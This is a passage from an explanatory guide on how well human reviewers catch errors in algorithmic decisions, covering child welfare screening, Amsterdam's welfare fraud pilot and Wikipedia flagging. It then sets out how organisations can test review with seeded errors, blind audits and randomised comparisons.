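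Workers corrected scores that were too high less often than scores that were too low. They investigated 57% of the reports that the screen wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports marked that way. They may have been more willing to make an unnecessary visit than to miss a child in danger.

These results don't prove that workers noticed when scores were wrong, because a worker who judged each report mainly on what the caller said would also have investigated serious reports with low scores. But workers didn't ignore the tool. After its introduction, they still investigated about 45% of all reports, but the share they investigated among reports that met the mandatory standard rose from 58% to 71%.

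De-Arteaga and colleagues identify several things that probably helped workers catch errors. Workers knew what the caller had said, and they could open the original records, which still contained the facts the tool had read as zeros. They had also learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, which may have encouraged workers to keep checking the records themselves. The researchers couldn't test these explanations separately. If experience without the tool was important, newer staff may catch fewer errors, so the county could have them handle some reports without seeing a score.

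The county fixed the fault and kept the tool. Cheng and colleagues (2022) later compared its workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that they found the tool's decisions would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding wrong ones. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with the workers' decisions, compared with the 20 points it would have been with the tool alone. A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that workers chose the right children to investigate, and the comparison is hypothetical because the county never let the tool decide alone.

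### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a Colorado trial of a similar tool that measured outcomes for children. The trial covered 4,681 children in one large county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five child protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. Someone first read the reported concern aloud. For a randomly chosen group of families, a team member could then look up each child's risk score.

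The teams didn't have to use the score and faced no penalty for ignoring it, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. They then talked until they all agreed on what to do.

Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated more children who were being harmed and fewer who were in better health, although they investigated about as many families as before and no more children with high scores.

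The tool and the workers had different information. The score summarised a family's history but did not account for the new report. The teams' notes suggest that this summary left them more time to discuss what had changed in the family. The gains came mostly in complicated cases, including those where workers said they were unsure.

The trial compared teams with and without a score. The county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so the trial didn't directly test whether workers improved on the algorithm. Grimon and Mills estimate that they did. After the trial, the county made the tool available for all reported children.

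### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People can be more willing to follow algorithmic advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned, a pattern called selective adherence. For example, a grants officer might question advice to refuse a hardship grant to a long-standing resident but accept the same advice about a recent immigrant.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow algorithmic advice more readily than human advice. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance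 if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment didn't defer more to the algorithm either, but they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

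The experiments don't show that officials generally follow advice selectively, though the civil servants may become less cautious as they forget the scandal. An overall catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that officers correct, can hide selective use of advice. If officers correct 12 of 20 wrong refusals for long-standing residents but only 6 of 20 for immigrants, their overall catch rate is 45%, even though they correct errors for long-standing residents twice as often.

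### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam's caseworkers check every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm meant to take over the first check and send fewer people to investigators.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that, in early tests, the city's algorithm was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city largely removed this difference by changing the weight given to each group in the training data. It then piloted the algorithm on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

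Smart Check led to more investigations instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating. The cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. It also showed new biases. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants.

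In the pilot, one enforcement employee checked each flag and a second investigated if necessary, according to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a Dutch public register of government algorithms. An employee from another department then made the final decision. Staff in that department could also refer applications that the algorithm hadn't flagged. The city prepared instructions and training to prevent automation bias, but the pilot's published results don't show whether they worked.

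Reviewers could clear a woman the algorithm had wrongly flagged, but by then she had faced a check that a similar man was more likely to avoid. Individual overrides can't correct this unfairness. Somebody has to compare error rates across groups and change the system or stop using it.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the Smart Check pilot. The city returned to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back was also a decision with biased results. Stopping the algorithm was reasonable because it caused more investigations without finding better cases, but the city should also have tried to correct its caseworkers' bias. By June 2025, it had postponed a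 promised report on that bias several times.

Opposition had begun well before the pilot. A committee of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to remove some variables, including age, and in March 2022 called for the experiment to end. The committee argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The elected council learned of the project only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Under Green's proposal to require democratic approval before an algorithm is used, this debate would have happened earlier, perhaps before the city had spent about €500,000.

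### How Wikipedia volunteers use flags

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and an edit usually appears immediately. Volunteers called patrollers look through lists of recent edits and undo the harmful ones. They are on the loop, since an edit stays unless somebody undoes it. The lists show whether each editor has an account and a profile page, and patrollers are often suspicious of editors who lack either.

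Patrollers can also switch on RCFilters, which puts a coloured flag beside an edit when its probability of being damaging, as estimated by a machine learning system called ORES, passes a cut-off. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, compared edits just below and just above these cut-offs in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Because the edits on either side had nearly identical scores, a jump in reverts at the cut-off was probably due to the flag.

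| Flag and type of editor | Reverted just below the cut-off | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging", with an account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Maybe damaging", without an account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Likely damaging", with an account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Likely damaging", without an account | 33.5% | 50.2% |

At the "likely damaging" cut-off, the gap between editors with and without accounts shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6. The flags made treatment more equal mainly by drawing attention to edits that patrollers would otherwise have trusted. Patrollers also reverted more edits by people without accounts, so the gap didn't shrink because they became more lenient towards that group.

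Patrollers seem to have kept some independent judgement, since about half of the edits just above the "likely damaging" cut-off survived. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also checked how often a third person undid a revert, since an undone revert suggests a mistake. Among reverts of editors without accounts, the share undone fell slightly at the same cut-off, from 3.1% to 2.8%. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because it misses wrong reverts that nobody undid.

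The results for profile pages showed the opposite pattern. Among people with accounts, a "maybe damaging" flag raised the share of edits reverted from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a profile page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one. Patrollers may have taken a flag more seriously when the editor already looked like a newcomer, a form of selective adherence. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, so the study can't establish this.

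The study found that patrollers were much less likely to revert an edit just below a cut-off for flagging than one just above it, even though it was almost as likely to be harmful. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since moved its models from ORES to a newer platform, but the study is still useful for grant programmes that rely on volunteers because it shows how strongly a flag can influence where they look.

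### Authority, information and consequences

| Service | Authority to override | Other information | Consequences for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Clerks could refuse the profile | An interview, but little time to consider it | Clerks feared repercussions from supervisors |
| Allegheny County | Workers were free to decide on most scored reports, but needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" investigation | The caller's account and the original records | A supervisor shared responsibility for the riskiest overrides |
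| Colorado county | Teams had full authority | The reported concern, family records and colleagues' knowledge | No penalty for ignoring the score, and the team decided together |
| Amsterdam | Staff could clear a flagged application or refer an unflagged one | The application and any investigation | Several employees shared the work |
| Wikipedia | Patrollers could revert an edit or leave it | The edit and the article's history | Another volunteer could publicly undo a revert |

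Formal authority explains little of the difference in override rates between Poland and Allegheny County. A Polish clerk could refuse a profile on the screen, while an Allegheny worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" investigation. Yet the clerks overrode under 1% of profiles, and the Allegheny workers didn't investigate 34% of the reports marked mandatory. Requiring approval makes an override harder, but a supervisor who agrees also protects the worker if the decision turns out badly. The Polish clerks, by contrast, expected their supervisors to blame them.

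The form of the advice may also matter. Poland's software assigned each person a category that staff could simply accept, whereas the child protection tools gave a risk score that workers had to weigh against a new report. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias is stronger when software recommends a specific action. But the services differed in many other ways, and only the Colorado study was a randomised trial, so the comparison can't show which factor mattered most.

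Public officials therefore don't seem to need a separate theory of how people treat algorithmic advice. The Polish clerks resembled hurried reviewers at a lender, while the child protection workers were more like loan officers who can interview an applicant. There is less evidence about volunteers. Wikipedia's patrollers choose their own work and can correct one another's mistakes within minutes, while a grants committee may refuse an application that nobody outside the meeting sees.

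A volunteer grants committee would probably learn more from Colorado's procedure. The chair could summarise each application, let members ask questions and only then reveal the AI's score. If the committee departs from the score, the minutes should record this as a joint decision and give the reason, so that no volunteer has to defend it alone.

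## Testing whether review catches errors

A committee that records every departure from the AI's score will know how often it disagreed with the software. But it can't tell how often it was right to disagree unless someone establishes which of the AI's outputs were wrong.

### Two reviewers who override 5% of cases

As the example of a 97% approval rate showed, good and poor reviewers can override equally often. Suppose Ruth and Colin each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50. Ruth overrides 40 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones. Colin picks his 50 at random, so he corrects only two or three errors and overturns about 47 right recommendations. Ruth leaves 20 errors, the 10 she missed and the 10 she added. Colin leaves about 95, nearly twice as many as the software would have made without him.

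Their other records could match too, with both spending six minutes on each file and writing a plausible reason on every form. A very short review time suggests that the reviewer didn't read the file, but a long one doesn't show that they understood it. The ICO reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and complete paperwork can hide that inconsistency.

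### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is a case with a known error, put in the review queue to measure how many such errors reviewers catch. Anthropic's dangerous command was one. Many airports use the method routinely. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. At many airports, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the images.

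A lender could run a similar test in five steps:

1. Somebody outside the review team copies past cases, replaces the personal details and gives each copy a wrong recommendation.
2. The same person prepares some copies with right recommendations.
3. A few copies enter the queue each week, looking like any other case.
4. The software records the reviewer's decision and prevents it from taking effect.
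5. The reviewer soon learns that the case was a test, and what the error was.

The second step matters because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. Cases with and without seeded errors are both needed to separate the ability to spot errors (d′) from a general readiness to reject (c). *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI systems on scientific papers, used a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms. It also graded the planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant. A lender could do the same so that its result doesn't depend on a few easy mistakes.

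The planted errors should resemble those the software makes. *Counting the Bandages* planted figures from the wrong period or company, and figures with two digits swapped. Some of the errors should also be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but a grants fund should still remove a quote or a page of accounts from some of the test applications.

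Reviewers may recognise a test case if it looks unrealistic. Screeners in the airport study judged that 34% of the test images either looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a local government corporation that analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, disguises its tests more carefully. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the center's quality division invents names and offences, packs the evidence as the police would and sends it through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018 the division submitted 973 test cases, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

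The quality division is separate from the laboratory's analysts and reports to senior management. Tests at US airports show why this independence matters. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, local staff ran secret tests in which people tried to carry banned items through checkpoints. When an outside contractor ran the same type of test at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse. Officials suspected that local staff had trouble keeping their tests secret, partly because screeners recognised the people carrying the items.

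Seeding errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to search screens of Ls for a T that was rarely there. When the researchers added test screens that always contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that the test screens worked by making people expect more targets, and that they helped mainly with targets like those on the test screens.

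A lender that measures a catch rate of 65% with seeding therefore can't assume that the rate will hold once seeding stops. Permanent seeding may be a useful safeguard, but only against the kinds of error it includes. It also takes time that reviewers could spend on other work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

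### What 26 catches out of 40 can prove

Suppose a credit union's loan officer catches 26 of 40 seeded errors, or 65%. With another 40 errors she might have caught 22 or 30. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where r is the share caught, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 26 out of 40, the interval runs from about 50% to 78%.

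| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 43% to 82% |
| 40 | 26 | 50% to 78% |
| 100 | 65 | 55% to 74% |
| 400 | 260 | 60% to 70% |

The officer has time for 18 checks a week. If two of them are seeded errors, she will review 40 of these in 20 weeks. At 20 minutes each, they take about 13 hours and cost £400 at £30 an hour, plus the time to prepare them. A colleague can look for false overrides by rereading the few real cases she overturns, so there is no need to seed an equal number of correct recommendations.

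For this money, the credit union learns that its officer is neither rubber-stamping nor catching nearly everything. It can't tell whether her catch rate is above or below the 60% assumed in the kitchen grant example. The difference may not matter much, because with the other costs in that example unchanged, the approval threshold is 3.9% at a catch rate of 50% and 2.5% at 78%.

Twenty cases are too few to rank staff. If one officer catches 14 of 20 errors and another catches 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. The intervals account only for chance, so if the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the true catch rate could be well below 50%.

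### A blind second reading of random cases

Seeded cases test the reviewer but not the rule that decides which cases she sees. To test that rule, an organisation has to reread real cases, including those it never escalated. Somebody outside the review team draws a random sample and removes the AI's output and the first reviewer's decision. A second reviewer then decides each case from the file. The Houston laboratory does something similar with some firearms evidence, where a manager compares the two examiners' conclusions before they discuss any difference. A lender could have a third person settle disagreements by checking the documents.

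Suppose that over three months, a lender's software decides 900 applications alone and escalates 100 to a human reviewer. Auditors reread 100 of the 900 and find three errors, which suggests about 27 in total. They also reread 50 of the escalated cases and find that the software was wrong in ten and the reviewer corrected seven of those, which suggests 20 errors and 14 corrections among all 100. Testing only the reviewer would show a catch rate of 70%, but review as a whole stopped only 14 of about 47 errors, or 30%.

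The estimate is rough because three errors in 100 cases are compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 8.5%. The share of all errors stopped could therefore be from about 15% to 48%, and uncertainty about the escalated cases widens that range further.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, gives another reason to read unflagged cases. When the AI detected every error it was assumed capable of finding, 21 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 reached it when unflagged cases also got ordinary review. When the AI detected fewer errors, those figures fell to 17 and 25, so the combined approach depended less on the AI's detection.

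Auditors who find no errors can't conclude that there are none. If the true error rate is x, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n. The error rate could still be 5% after 60 clean cases, but is probably below 1% after 300. The grants fund with a threshold of 3.3% would need about 92 clean cases to be reasonably confident that the error rate for a type of application is below it. At 20 minutes each, these would take 31 hours, more than a month's work for its six volunteers. A small fund should therefore spread an audit over a year, or audit only the decisions that would do most harm if they were wrong.

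A second reviewer also misses errors. If both reviewers overlook the same forged bank statement, the audit will count that case as right. Auditors can reduce the problem by checking a few files against outside evidence, for example by calling the bank.

### AI alone, a person alone, or both

Neither test shows whether the reviewer makes better decisions with the AI than without it, or whether the AI would do better unaided. A randomised comparison can, in four steps:

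1. The organisation chooses cases whose right answers it knows or will learn later.
2. It randomly decides, for each case, whether the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation.
3. The software records a recommendation for every case, even when the reviewer can't see it.
4. Somebody compares the errors of the AI alone, the person alone and the two together, giving more weight to costlier errors.

Because of the third step, the AI never has to decide a real case alone. Researchers used this approach in a field experiment in which a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial, sometimes with an algorithm's advice and sometimes without.

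Many studies don't test the AI working alone, although that comparison can change the conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Recchia and colleagues cite, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

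The combination beat both when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

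Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone scored 73%. A lender that compared only its officers with and without AI could see a similar gain and miss that the AI would have done better alone. The radiologists Moehring studied gained little from AI advice, although he told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them.

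The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. A later analysis of generative AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, reaches much the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies. It uses AI agents to find papers and extract their results, and its October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 results could be used for the second comparison, because the other experiments hadn't tested the AI alone. The studies also varied widely, so neither average can predict how a particular credit union's officers will do.

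Most small organisations can't run a conclusive comparison of their own. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 85%, a lender needs about 900 cases with the AI's advice and 900 without. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% takes only about 80 of each. A group of credit unions using the same software could pool their cases, but a credit union acting alone will usually learn more from seeded errors and random audits.

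### Why a one-day trial can mislead

Reviewers may treat an AI differently after three months than on the first morning. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide its effect accordingly:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose officers are right in 80% of cases without AI, 88% on their first day with it and 84% after three months. The immediate effect is 8 percentage points, the habituation effect is −4 and the total effect is 4. A one-day trial would measure twice the benefit that remains after three months. A one-day trial can also understate the benefit if officers need time to learn where the AI is weak.

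Wang and Baiocchi define a separate "skilling effect", which is how having used the AI changes people's performance once it is taken away. If loan officers who had used the AI then got 77% of decisions right without it, compared with 80% for colleagues who had never used it, they would have lost some of their own skill. A lender should want to know this before a long outage forces its officers to work without the AI.

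Of 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 checked whether the AI's effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the AI was removed. Randomising case by case doesn't measure these effects properly, because reviewers who see the AI in only half their cases get less used to it than they would in real work. Wang and Baiocchi instead assign each reviewer to a schedule at random. Some reviewers have the AI throughout, some never have it, some gain it at different dates, and some start with it and lose it at different dates. A trial with five periods needs ten reviewers to fill each schedule once, and far more for reliable results. In one of their simulations, where reviewers drifted strongly towards agreeing with the AI, the design beat case-by-case randomisation only with about 175 reviewers or more.

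Few community organisations have 175 reviewers. A credit union can still start its officers on the AI a month apart, and repeat the seeded test every quarter with new errors of similar difficulty. It should track the catch rate separately from overall accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an officer who is right 80% of the time without it can improve to 90% by accepting all its answers and catching none of its errors.

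Short experiments may also understate how well reviewers would do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the studies in Vaccaro's 2024 analysis. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 decisions and no feedback on which were right. In the few studies that gave feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in the rest they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). The evidence for a difference is tentative, and no study had varied feedback at random, but it is still a reason to tell officers the right answer after every seeded case.

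### When nobody learns the right answer

A lender sees which of its borrowers repay, but never learns whether the people it refused would have done so.

If a lender assigns applications to officers at random, differences between officers give some evidence of how often rejected applicants would have defaulted. Suppose two officers each get 1,000 applications. The first makes 600 loans, of which 30 default, and the second makes 700, of which 50 default. The second officer's 100 extra loans seem to have led to 20 extra defaults, a rate of 20%. This assumes that the second officer would also have approved everyone the first approved. Even then, because of chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%.

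A more direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of applicants whom the lender would otherwise have narrowly refused. Keeping the loans small limits the lender's losses, but a default also harms the borrower, so the lender shouldn't include people who plainly can't afford to repay. The lender will learn little about applicants far below the cut-off. Credit records may show how refused applicants managed loans from other lenders, but those who found another lender probably differ from those who didn't, and their loans had different terms.

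A lender can use seeded errors to test whether reviewers catch factual mistakes without waiting to see which loans default. If the software misreads a monthly income of £1,200 as £12,000, that is an error whether or not the borrower repays. But seeded errors can't show whether an officer was right to trust an applicant's explanation for a bad year.

Many grant and governance decisions have no agreed right answer, even years later. A fund can still test the factual parts, such as eligibility, the budget arithmetic and whether a payment matches the text that members approved. For judgments of quality, it can ask several people to score the same applications independently and see whether the AI differs from them more than they differ from each other. Like DAO-AI's match with past votes, this measures agreement rather than quality. Members can also set a standard in advance for judging results,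 as with the disputed DAO votes, but they can't apply it to projects they refused, because those have no results to judge.

A DAO can test its signers with a payment request whose description doesn't match the recipient, as long as the money would go to another account the DAO controls. It shouldn't put a false proposal to a public vote, because members might act on it before learning it was a test.

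### Changing the gate as results arrive

An organisation should decide what each result would lead to before it sees any, or it will be tempted to explain away the bad ones. A grants fund with an approval threshold of 3.3% could adopt this rule for each type of application that its software handles:

| Result of the random audit | What the fund does |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is below 3.3%, as with no errors in 100 cases (upper limit 3%) | Lets the software decide this type alone after a second result like it, and keeps auditing |
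| The interval includes 3.3%, as with 2 errors in 100 (0.6% to 7%) | Changes nothing and audits more cases |
| The whole interval is above 3.3%, as with 10 errors in 100 (5.5% to 17%) | Sends every application of this type to an officer immediately |
| One very serious error, such as a payment to a fraudster | Stops automatic decisions of this type until somebody has found the cause |

The rule deliberately makes loosening the gate slower than tightening it. If the true error rate is exactly at the threshold, about one audit in 20 will still look good enough by luck. A fund that loosened the gate after a single good result would have nearly a one-in-five chance of doing so by mistake within four audits. Requiring two good results in a row cuts the chance to about 1 in 400 for any given pair of audits. But good software will often fail these audits too. With a true error rate of 1%, an audit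 of 100 cases finds no errors only 37% of the time, so a fund that wants to automate more must pay for larger audits.

If the seeded tests show a catch rate clearly below 50%, the fund should give officers more time or a better screen and test again before it raises the threshold. Meanwhile, a second person can check decisions that are hard to reverse. The fund should restart the audits after any major change to the software, the application form or the review team, because the old results come from a different system.

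Reviewers should see their own results soon after each test, and their managers should see them in confidence. The board or committee needs the totals, the intervals and the number of planned tests that nobody ran. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no data from their image tests in one year, which left national officials unable to rely on the results. Members and applicants should get a yearly summary, including how many errors the audits found in refusals. The software supplier needs to know the types of error, but not which reviewer missed them.

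Somebody also has to check that the results lead to changes. The US airport security agency sent out recommendations after every six months of secret tests, but it neither required airports to follow them nor tracked whether they did.

### Are secret test cases fair to staff and volunteers?

The argument for keeping tests secret is that people behave differently when they know about them. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on hidden samples than on announced ones. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that announced tests may overstate accuracy because they don't resemble ordinary casework. Loan applicants have a strong interest in accurate measurement because they could lose a loan through careless review.

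A secret test deceives the people who take it. A volunteer who spends 20 minutes of an evening on an invented application may feel tricked, and a clerk with an impossible hourly target may see the test as a trap. If managers use the results to punish people, staff will try to spot the tests and may reject sound cases to be safe.

An organisation can tell staff that it tests them without revealing which cases are tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced publicly that analysts in three of its disciplines no longer knew whether they were doing real casework or taking a test. A lender could tell its staff how many tests to expect and how it will use the results, reveal each test soon after the decision, and let reviewers challenge cases they think unfair. It should count the tests as part of their workload, and it shouldn't discipline anybody over a score from 20 cases. It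 should check what employment and data protection law allows before it stores individual results.

On these terms, secret tests are fair for paid reviewers who decide about other people's money or homes. Volunteers have a stronger claim to refuse, since they are giving their time and could leave. A committee can vote on whether to have secret tests and ask for results only for the group as a whole. If it votes against them, it can spend one evening a year on ten practice applications that everyone knows may contain errors. The score will probably overstate how well the committee usually catches errors, because members are unlikely to be more careful on an ordinary evening. A poor score would therefore still be a clear warning.
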